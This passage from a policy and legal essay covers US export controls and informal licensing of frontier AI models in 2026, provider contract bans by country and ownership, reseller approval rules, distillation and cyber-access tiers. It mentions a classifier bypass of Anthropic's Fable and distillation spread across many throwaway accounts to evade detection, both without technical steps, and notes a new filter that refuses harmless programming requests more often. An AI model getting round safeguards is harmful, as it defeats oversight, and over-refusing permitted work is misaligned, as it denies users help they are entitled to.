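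On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order, and who in the administration could restore access. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply-chain risk" (covered in a later section), so some observers suspected that the order was another punishment. Rozenshtein mentioned that suspicion, along with reports that the government did not plan similar controls on comparable models.

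### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15, and its co-founder Tom Brown later negotiated with Lutnick. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

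The version with fewer safeguards returned first, while Fable stayed offline. A named list of security teams and infrastructure operators can substitute for safeguards because the government knows who the users are. Fable was open to anyone with an account, so its safety depended on the filters in dispute. The list also solved the practical problem with the first letter, since Anthropic could check whether a customer was on the list without asking about any employee's nationality.

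The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three reasons Lutnick gave in his letter: Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

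Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with government testers. It would also tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and set aside computing power for official research. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier, but the department now receiving these promises had just shut down Anthropic's best product and said it might do so again.

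Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable, which blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't cover other methods. But during ordinary programming, the new filter blocked harmless requests more often than the old one, which Anthropic had already set to err heavily on the side of refusal. A programmer who gets such a refusal sees that Opus 4.8 is answering instead, but has no official to complain to, because no published rule required the change. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI found both the new safeguards and those in place when Commerce acted extremely strong.

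### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS usually controls exports through published regulations that specify which items need a licence and for which countries. But Part 744 of the regulations also allows it to tell one company privately that certain transactions now need a licence, and the company must comply from then on. BIS does not have to invite public comment first, and Kessler told the House committee that it does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

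Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both examine the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Under section 744.22 of the regulations, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A foreign intelligence service would clearly want a model that finds security flaws, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives this fear some basis. But the letter also covered ordinary users, such as a Canadian accountant or a Japanese hospital, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on military intelligence risk.

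The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process.

Even if these provisions apply, Anthropic needs a licence only when it exports something. The clearest candidate is the model's weights (its trained parameters). The AI Diffusion Rule had put the weights of some closed models under export control, but Commerce was not enforcing it. The weights also stay on Anthropic's machines when a customer sends a request, so a control on them would have affected foreign employees who work with the weights, but not ordinary users. Rozenshtein noted that such a control might have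 excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

The letter went further by relying on the idea of a deemed export. Under section 734.13(b), a company makes a deemed export when it releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, if a Canadian engineer works in Seattle on a temporary visa and her employer shows her the source code of a controlled program, the employer has exported the code to Canada, even though it has not left the building. The rule makes sense because she could take what she has learned back to Canada.

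If the same engineer asks Fable to check her spelling, she receives a few corrected sentences and sees none of the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though this is slow and difficult, and the regulations do not treat that possibility as a release.

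That last point matters because Commerce's best argument concerns distillation. A competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, acquiring some of the original's ability without seeing the weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Commerce could therefore argue that access to the model gradually gives away the technology. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering from object code. That comparison is reasonable, but a court could reject it if distillation turned out to be much easier. Commerce's argument is weaker for small uses, such as having a model check one email, which reveal little of the model's ability.

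Rozenshtein suggested another argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. If Fable gave a foreign user the information needed to complete an attack tool, that answer might be controlled technology. This theory avoids the difficulty about release, because the user receives the answer. But it would support a ban only on certain answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spelling. Lutnick also did not identify any controlled items that the model's answers would help to build. To defend a complete ban under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold back the dangerous answers, and that depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

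For users abroad, the question is whether Anthropic exports the model when it sends them a reply. BIS's old opinions that remote computing is not an export were still on its website in June. Mayer Brown adds that the House would hardly have passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill described in the previous section, if BIS could already regulate remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has. BIS avoided the issue in its November rule on remote access by licensing the chips themselves.

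Other legal bases have problems too. The Treasury Department's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce could have published a control under 0Y521, its temporary category for newly sensitive items. Mayer Brown recommends this for the future, because every developer could then read the technical threshold. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the shutdown and before the full letter was public, called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the letter, concluded that the letter's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

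On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable, sued the government in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case before the court ruled.

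Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said, in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was speaking for her client, but no judge has answered the question. The order ended after eighteen days, when the suit was a week old. If Commerce sends another letter, neither the department nor the company that receives it will have a ruling to rely on.

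### OpenAI's staged release

The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI, without sending a letter, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reported on June 25 that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the talks said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model.

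OpenAI agreed, and announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 26, 2026) that only a few trusted partners would get the models at first and that their participation had been "shared with the government". In the same post, it objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from security teams as well as from everyone else. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had reached the highest danger level in the company's safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

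OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that the government had approved the first customers to use the model, which suggests that "shared with" meant more than telling officials who the customers were. OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. About 20 customers had access at the start, and OpenAI did not identify them. An organisation missing from the list could not tell whether OpenAI had left it out or an official had objected.

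CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light" for wide release. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The models went on general release the next day. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the preceding weeks. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) indicates that the talks affected more than the release date.

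In the terms used earlier, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was delegated enforcement, because it bound the company to restrict its users. The limit on GPT-5.6 was requested enforcement. Anthropic had also received a request first and turned it down, so OpenAI knew what could follow a refusal when it received its own. But fear may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. The person who described the talks to Axios said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown.

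### A framework that nobody outside can read

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not publish the framework. Outsiders had expected to see the details because the executive order had classified the hacking test but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

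The next day, officials went through the framework with a group that included those three companies, Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). On August 4, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) described parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

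A developer that was not at the meeting does not know whether its next model is covered, and it cannot ask to become a trusted partner because it has not seen the criteria. Many companies with less advanced models seemed likely to fall outside the framework, so they would avoid the review but have no say in it.

The framework also excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. There is a practical reason for this: officials cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. But Kraakman's condition about alternatives applies, because people can turn to open models instead. The review therefore protects the public only from what closed models can do and open ones cannot yet. If open models are a few months behind, a 30-day review takes up a good part of that time.

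On September 29, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

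These commitments concern how a company supervises itself, whereas the June letter and the GPT-5.6 request determined which customers it could serve. Outside audits could still affect access to later models, because officials might use them to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough. It is unclear whether customers or rival developers would see those audits.

### Licensing in all but name

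Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the administration set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public gets access. The export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to any company that declines to take part.

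Kessler's testimony is the strongest public evidence for this. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers did not take the route in the June order. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 in June without breaking any rule. But if it had, it could have received a letter like Anthropic's the same evening.

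Calling the American system "licensing" makes it sound better than it is in one respect, because an ordinary licensing agency publishes its criteria and issues a decision that the applicant can challenge. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules". OpenAI had no formal refusal to appeal in June.

Conner worries most about favouritism. He imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. He says secrecy would make such favouritism possible, but does not claim it has happened. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (October 2026) still lists basic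 unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Heath wrote before the letter to Anthropic and started from a different concern. Heath argues that the second Trump administration rewards allies, punishes enemies and sets rules by controlling chokepoints, political scientists' term for points in a network that others must pass through. On this view, the large AI companies are targets but also gain from a partnership with the White House, because a closed circle of trusted partners protects their position and makes it harder for smaller firms to catch up.

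Events since then fit parts of this account. The leading companies helped shape a framework that smaller ones have not seen, and law firms were soon advising clients to position themselves for trusted-partner status. But Anthropic, though an insider, lost its newest products for eighteen days, and OpenAI openly disliked the limit on GPT-5.6. Heath had distinguished the voluntary order from export controls, which carry criminal penalties. Ten days after the order, Commerce used those penalties as well. Open models are also excluded, so users can get around the chokepoint, at least if they can manage with a somewhat weaker model.

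The first argument for fast executive action is that harm can come long before an agency could finish a public rulemaking. If a model lets strangers break into hospitals or power grids, they can do so in the first week. A closed model is also unusually easy to recall, because nobody keeps a copy after the provider switches it off. Officials may have intelligence that they cannot publish without helping an attacker. Conner himself says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic protested the order, but in the same statement it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute made the process transparent and fair and tied it to technical facts.

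Urgency is a good reason to act before explaining, but the company has since changed its filters and the model is back on sale, so urgency is a poor reason to withhold an explanation now. It also does not explain why the order covered all foreigners when the stated risk came from military intelligence services in a few countries. Kessler responded to calls for more rules by saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

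Congress could let the government restrict models quickly but require it to explain its decisions. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That power would probably not have covered Fable, since Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. To cover such a case, a statute would have to define how much evidence of danger is enough to restrict a model before anyone has been hurt, a question that Anthropic and Commerce settled in private.

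## Contract bans by country, ownership and resale

The Commerce Department's letter restricted two Claude models for eighteen days, but Anthropic's ordinary contract has excluded whole countries for years. Since September 2025, it has also excluded companies elsewhere whose controlling owners are in those countries. American law requires only a small part of this. OpenAI has concentrated on resale instead. Since November 20, 2026, any service has needed OpenAI's approval to give other people direct access to its models.

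### From a list of countries to an ownership test

Anthropic at first restricted access only by location. Its March 2024 terms for Claude on Google Cloud let customers use the service only in the countries and regions it supported (Anthropic, 2024). A company that could not open an account in Shanghai could still open one in Singapore by registering a subsidiary there. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes Chinese groups using Singapore subsidiaries to get round the controls. It names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms that a stricter rule could affect.

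Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) set the stricter rule, excluding any organisation controlled from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. That includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argued that governments like China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their managers prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude's answers to train their own models and then compete with American firms.

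The first reason is about national security, while the second is at least partly about business. But the rule also cost Anthropic revenue, which an executive put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The ownership test was new, but Anthropic already limited use by place and OpenAI's products were not available in China either. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated the change when it called the rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China.

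This was anticipatory enforcement only in a loose sense. Anthropic acted before any law required it to, but it called for strong export controls in the same announcement, so it was hardly trying to prevent regulation.

Majority ownership is also a rough measure of the danger Anthropic described, though customers can at least look it up. A Chinese pension fund might own 60 per cent of a Danish dairy and never see its computer systems, while a company with 30 per cent Chinese ownership might employ all its engineers in Beijing. Anthropic's broader test of control and its rule on location cover some of the cases that the ownership percentage misses.

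### What changed in November 2026

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, describes most of the changes in the new *Usage Policy* (2026) as clarifications. The policy took effect on November 12. The day before, Russian news outlets and Telegram channels reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported regions page and found no difference, so the reported ban was already in place.

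Under the current rules, a person in an unsupported region may not use Claude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), a company is excluded if it is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority of it. Meduza adds that if a company is registered in such a region, its employees in supported countries are also excluded, such as an analyst in Dubai who works for a Russian bank. The 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as majority owners, so the present wording more clearly covers a firm owned by a few wealthy individuals in Moscow.

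None of these tests depends on a person's nationality. A Chinese citizen who lives in Lisbon and works for a Portuguese company passes all of them. Lutnick's letter would have excluded her from Fable, since it covered every "foreign person". But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users say Anthropic closed their accounts after an identity check showed a Chinese passport, while others say they kept access. Meduza had carried similar complaints in October from holders of Russian passports. Anthropic may have had other evidence about where these people were, or it may have treated the passport as evidence of where they lived. The users' reports don't show which. If Anthropic did treat the passport that way, the rule is harsher in practice than on paper.

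### How the rule reaches a customer's customers

The ownership test is in Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy, not its *Usage Policy*. It applies to business customers through the *Commercial Terms*, which let "Customer and its Users" use the service only if they comply with both policies. The *Usage Policy* also forbids customers to give others, "including end users", access that violates the regional rules. Together these clauses create a flow-down, so the homework firm from the first section has to keep its own users within Anthropic's regional limits, even if the students have never heard of Anthropic.

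Neither clause specifies how the firm should do this. Anthropic does not require a passport check or a search of company registers, but its ban on providing access applies even to a customer that does not know it is breaking the rule. The firm must therefore decide how much checking is enough, and it bears the risk of being wrong. It must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, a duty that Anthropic's *K12 Terms* repeat for schools. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the customer likewise accepts responsibility for everything it sends to the model and for all use of the answers. Edwards and colleagues found in 2023 that providers were pushing responsibility onto users, and these clauses also push it onto the companies between providers and users.

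### OpenAI's approval rule for routers

A model router gives a customer one account and one key for models from many providers. The customer chooses a model, or lets the router choose the cheapest adequate one, and the router forwards the request. An AI gateway does much the same and often adds logging and spending limits. Businesses use them for good reasons, such as switching to a second model when the first is down, but the provider sees the router's account instead of the customer's.

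Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service through which third parties directly access OpenAI's models, must obtain prior review and approval. Using a model only to power an application's own features does not trigger this requirement, so the homework app is exempt while it answers chemistry questions. If the firm added a page where students could pick a GPT model and ask it anything, it would be less clear whether the app needed approval, because OpenAI does not define direct access.

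The policy's change log shows that until October 2022 developers needed OpenAI's approval for their applications, and until that November they had to register them. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations. Four years later it has brought back advance approval, but only for intermediaries, where its monitoring is weakest.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, examine suspected misuse, address problems and align their enforcement. These duties come from OpenAI's announcement; the Usage Policies contain only the requirement to get approval. A router will have to find out from OpenAI how quickly it must investigate a complaint or how much it must log, and its customers may never learn either. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds that existing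 agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them, so two routers may work under different terms.

The resale trade that OpenAI wants to control is large, especially in China. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes resellers that charge 5 to 30 per cent of the official price by drawing on pools of accounts. It cites an audit in which resold models scored up to 47 per cent below the official version and failed nearly 46 per cent of fingerprint tests, which try to identify a model from its answers. One reseller, b.ai, has more than two million users and lets people log in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change its business substantially or to give up GPT models, since it can hardly investigate customers it cannot identify.

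Huxiu suggests that OpenAI offered resellers approval instead of banning them outright because they reach small and risky customers whom OpenAI can't easily serve, and because approved resellers can watch for attempts to copy its models. This is the site's interpretation, but it fits the resellers' duties. Huxiu also thinks approval could protect large, compliant routers such as OpenRouter from cheaper rivals.

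### A Singapore subsidiary behind a router

Suppose a company registered and run in Singapore makes design software. A manufacturer headquartered in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of it, and a Singaporean family owns the rest. The company's engineers all work in Singapore. They open an account with a router that offers both Claude and GPT models.

Under Anthropic's contract, the company passes the tests of place, incorporation and headquarters, but fails on ownership. It therefore breaks the rules with its first request, whatever the purpose, and the router breaks them by providing access. To avoid this, the router would have to ask every business customer where its staff work, where it is registered and run, and who owns it, then trace the ownership of each owner. The router also needs Anthropic's authorisation, because the Usage Policy separately forbids reselling or proxying Claude "through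 unauthorized means". Anthropic can check the router and monitor its traffic, but cannot directly see who owns the subsidiary.

OpenAI's published Usage Policies contain no ownership test, so the subsidiary that Anthropic excludes could use GPT through an approved router if its engineers stay in Singapore and design software. OpenAI would have to review the router before approving it. The router would then have to apply the safeguards, investigate if, for example, the subsidiary starts to request malware, and block anyone using the account from China, where OpenAI does not offer its products. OpenAI could still exclude the subsidiary by adding an ownership condition to the router's own agreement.

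This chain of checks can fail at several places, starting with the share register. The subsidiary's register might show only a holding company in a third country. Suppose the Shanghai manufacturer owns 60 per cent of that holding company, which owns 80 per cent of the subsidiary. Multiplying the two gives 48 per cent, just under the limit. But the manufacturer has a majority at each step and can choose the subsidiary's directors. It therefore has control, and the subsidiary is still excluded. A router that only multiplies the percentages would let the subsidiary through. So would a router that checked ownership once, when the manufacturer had 45 per cent, and did not check again after it bought more shares.

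The records may also identify only the router, not its customers. If the router sends all its customers' requests under one key, the provider sees a single very busy account. Giving each customer a code helps, but a company that OpenAI bans at one router can get a new code at another. OpenAI therefore wants its partners to coordinate, which Huxiu takes to mean that a user banned on one site must not get access on the next. To do that, the partners need a shared way to recognise customers, which a customer may evade by signing up under a different company name.

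An approved router may also sell access to an unapproved one. The second router may look like an ordinary software company in Singapore while selling access to anyone with a phone number. Some resellers avoid the business channel and route traffic through consumer subscriptions, so the traffic appears to come from hundreds of private individuals. Anthropic explicitly bans this in its Usage Policy but still has to detect it.

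A router that serves an excluded company could lose access to Claude for all its customers, so it has the same reason as a cloud operator to turn away customers who might be excluded. A large router has more to lose and will probably be stricter. A Singaporean company with 40 per cent Chinese ownership might then be unable to find a provider, although no contract excludes it.

### Where the contracts go further than export law

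American export law would treat the same subsidiary much more leniently. Under BIS's November rule, its Chinese parent would matter only if the subsidiary rented computing power on a large scale, and the rule does not cover sending questions to Claude. No general export rule requires Anthropic to refuse a software firm in Singapore because of its shareholders, though Commerce could require this by sending another letter like the one in June.

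Under the Treasury Department's 50 percent rule, sanctions that freeze a person's assets also apply to any company in which sanctioned persons together own 50 per cent or more. The rule depends on who is named on the sanctions list, so if the Shanghai manufacturer isn't listed, its subsidiary isn't affected. Anthropic's ownership test instead counts every company in the region, whatever it makes. The Treasury's threshold is slightly stricter, because it includes ownership of exactly 50 per cent, while Anthropic's requires more than 50.

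Anthropic's contract also covers all of its models, however weak, and any amount of use. Anthropic can change its list by editing a web page, whereas BIS usually has to publish a regulation and give reasons. A company that breaks export law can face fines and prosecution, but one that breaks Anthropic's regional rule will normally lose its account.

### Copying a model through its API

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, gives both companies a commercial reason for these rules as well as a security reason. Both have said that Chinese laboratories copied their models' abilities this way, using large numbers of accounts and third-party services to hide their identity. Outsiders can't easily check these accusations because only the providers have the logs. A model may also resemble GPT or Claude partly because the public web now contains many of their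 answers.

The copying is hard to detect from any single request. A laboratory that wants a million worked solutions in mathematics could send 50 questions a day from each of 1,000 accounts and finish in 20 days. Each account would look as if it belonged to a hard-working student. The provider has to compare accounts to find shared payment methods, or suspiciously similar questions sent at the same hours. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids using several accounts to avoid detection.

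Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without permission, while OpenAI forbids it only for models meant as alternatives or substitutes for its own. OpenAI lists what counts in much more detail. For such models, customers may not use its models to write training tasks, to score or rank another model's answers, or to select training data. The ban also covers a contractor who prepares the data but never trains the model. Under these terms, a hospital that wanted to train a small program to sort its letters would need Anthropic's permission to use Claude's answers, but probably wouldn't need OpenAI's permission to use GPT's.

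OpenAI's safety reason for its ban is that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. This concern applies more to dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, than to ones like writing good summaries. OpenAI also bans attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the working that a model produces before its answer, which would be valuable training material for a rival. Beyond their contracts, the companies have closed suspicious accounts and looked for patterns of mass extraction.

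### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, who works on law and computer science at Princeton, doubt that many of these terms would survive in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they note that an author can attach conditions to a book because copyright law forbids copying it without permission. But American copyright protects human authorship, so a model's answers mostly have no copyright, and its weights, which an automatic process produces, probably have none either. If nobody owns the material, a licence gives users no permission they didn't already have, and its conditions become much harder to enforce.

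OpenAI's contract makes a copyright claim even harder, because its Business Terms assign to the customer all of OpenAI's rights, "if any", in the output. A customer who trains a model on that output may be breaching the contract, but OpenAI has already transferred any rights it had in the material.

OpenAI would therefore have to sue for breach of contract under state law. Lemley and Henderson see a second obstacle in preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. American courts disagree about how far preemption reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court enforced the licence on a CD of telephone listings, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics. Lemley and Henderson think that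 a ban on building competing models would fare worse than a ban on harmful uses. They also found that model developers had suspended accounts, but that none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms.

A provider of hosted models can reasonably reply that it is selling access to a service on its own machines and does not need a copyright to set conditions on that access. *ProCD* supports this argument, as does the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won early rulings under the federal computer-hacking statute, but in 2022 a judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, whose users need no continuing service, and for people who find a model's answers on a public website and have never agreed to the provider's terms.

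Copyright law seems less likely to preempt the regional and ownership rules than the ban on training, because it has no equivalent to a rule about who may open an account. Anthropic would have more trouble showing a loss. The Singapore subsidiary paid for every request, so its breach earned Anthropic money, and American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach rather than compensate for it. If the real user was a laboratory in China, Anthropic would first have to prove who was behind the accounts and then get a judgment enforced there.

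Suspending an account avoids nearly all of this. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow its service or close its account if it suspects that the customer "may have violated" the policy. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service or anyone else. Neither company has to prove a loss, and the customer has to appeal or sue to get the account back. If the customer sues, the company can cite the clause that allowed it to stop service in its defence, even if that clause would be a weak basis for a claim against the customer.

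Lemley and Henderson recognise that weak terms leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but they would rather legislatures decide which uses of AI are wrong. They worry that private terms restrict competition and discourage honest research. OpenAI's policy, for instance, bans "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher who depends on her account will probably obey that ban without checking whether a court would enforce it.

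Suspending an account can't undo copying that has already happened, because the laboratory keeps the answers and any model it trained on them. A laboratory using 1,000 throwaway accounts loses a few days when a provider closes some of them, but the Singapore software company, which gave its real name and built its product around one model, may have to rebuild the product.

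## Identity checks and filters for cybersecurity uses

A provider can check a customer's country or ownership before the customer sends any requests. These checks are little help in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may live in the same city and type the same words. For example, after a software company publishes a fix for a security flaw, a hospital engineer who has installed it may want a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to check that the fix works. An extortionist may want the same exploit to attack hospitals that haven't installed the fix. A classifier that is given only the request cannot distinguish between them.

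OpenAI and Anthropic filter hacking requests from the general public, but let people who pass an identity check use a model that refuses fewer requests.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that the risk depends on the user as well as the model. The company wanted to rely on objective criteria, such as identity checks, because it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift away from restricting what models can do.

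OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates three levels of access using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a small group, did run it and took over the test machine. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled, so the different results mostly reflect what each user was permitted to do.

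OpenAI now calls its two tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply. Red also covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and only organisations can apply. The newest and strongest models generally require Red. For example, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red and a separate approval.

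Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan. The identity check includes a government ID and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a physical security key to sign in, which makes it harder for a thief to take over a verified person's account. Organisations may have to describe their security work and what they want the model for. They cannot resell their access or use it to serve customers, but a separate partner programme lets approved security firms build the models into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

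A user's stated purpose is the hardest part to verify. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but that permission is usually a private agreement between two companies, which the model cannot confirm. A verified tester could still attack someone else's system without permission. The identity check works mainly as a deterrent, because the provider would know whose account was used.

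The check can also go wrong. If an applicant fails it, OpenAI's support staff cannot override or explain the decision. OpenAI recently found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised for what it called its own error, but the users had to apply again with no guarantee of regaining access.

### Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos

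Anthropic started with a much shorter list of users. In April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave an early version of Mythos to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

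When Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable in June, it relied on classifiers to hold back these abilities. Anthropic trained them to sort requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power plant | Blocks all of it |
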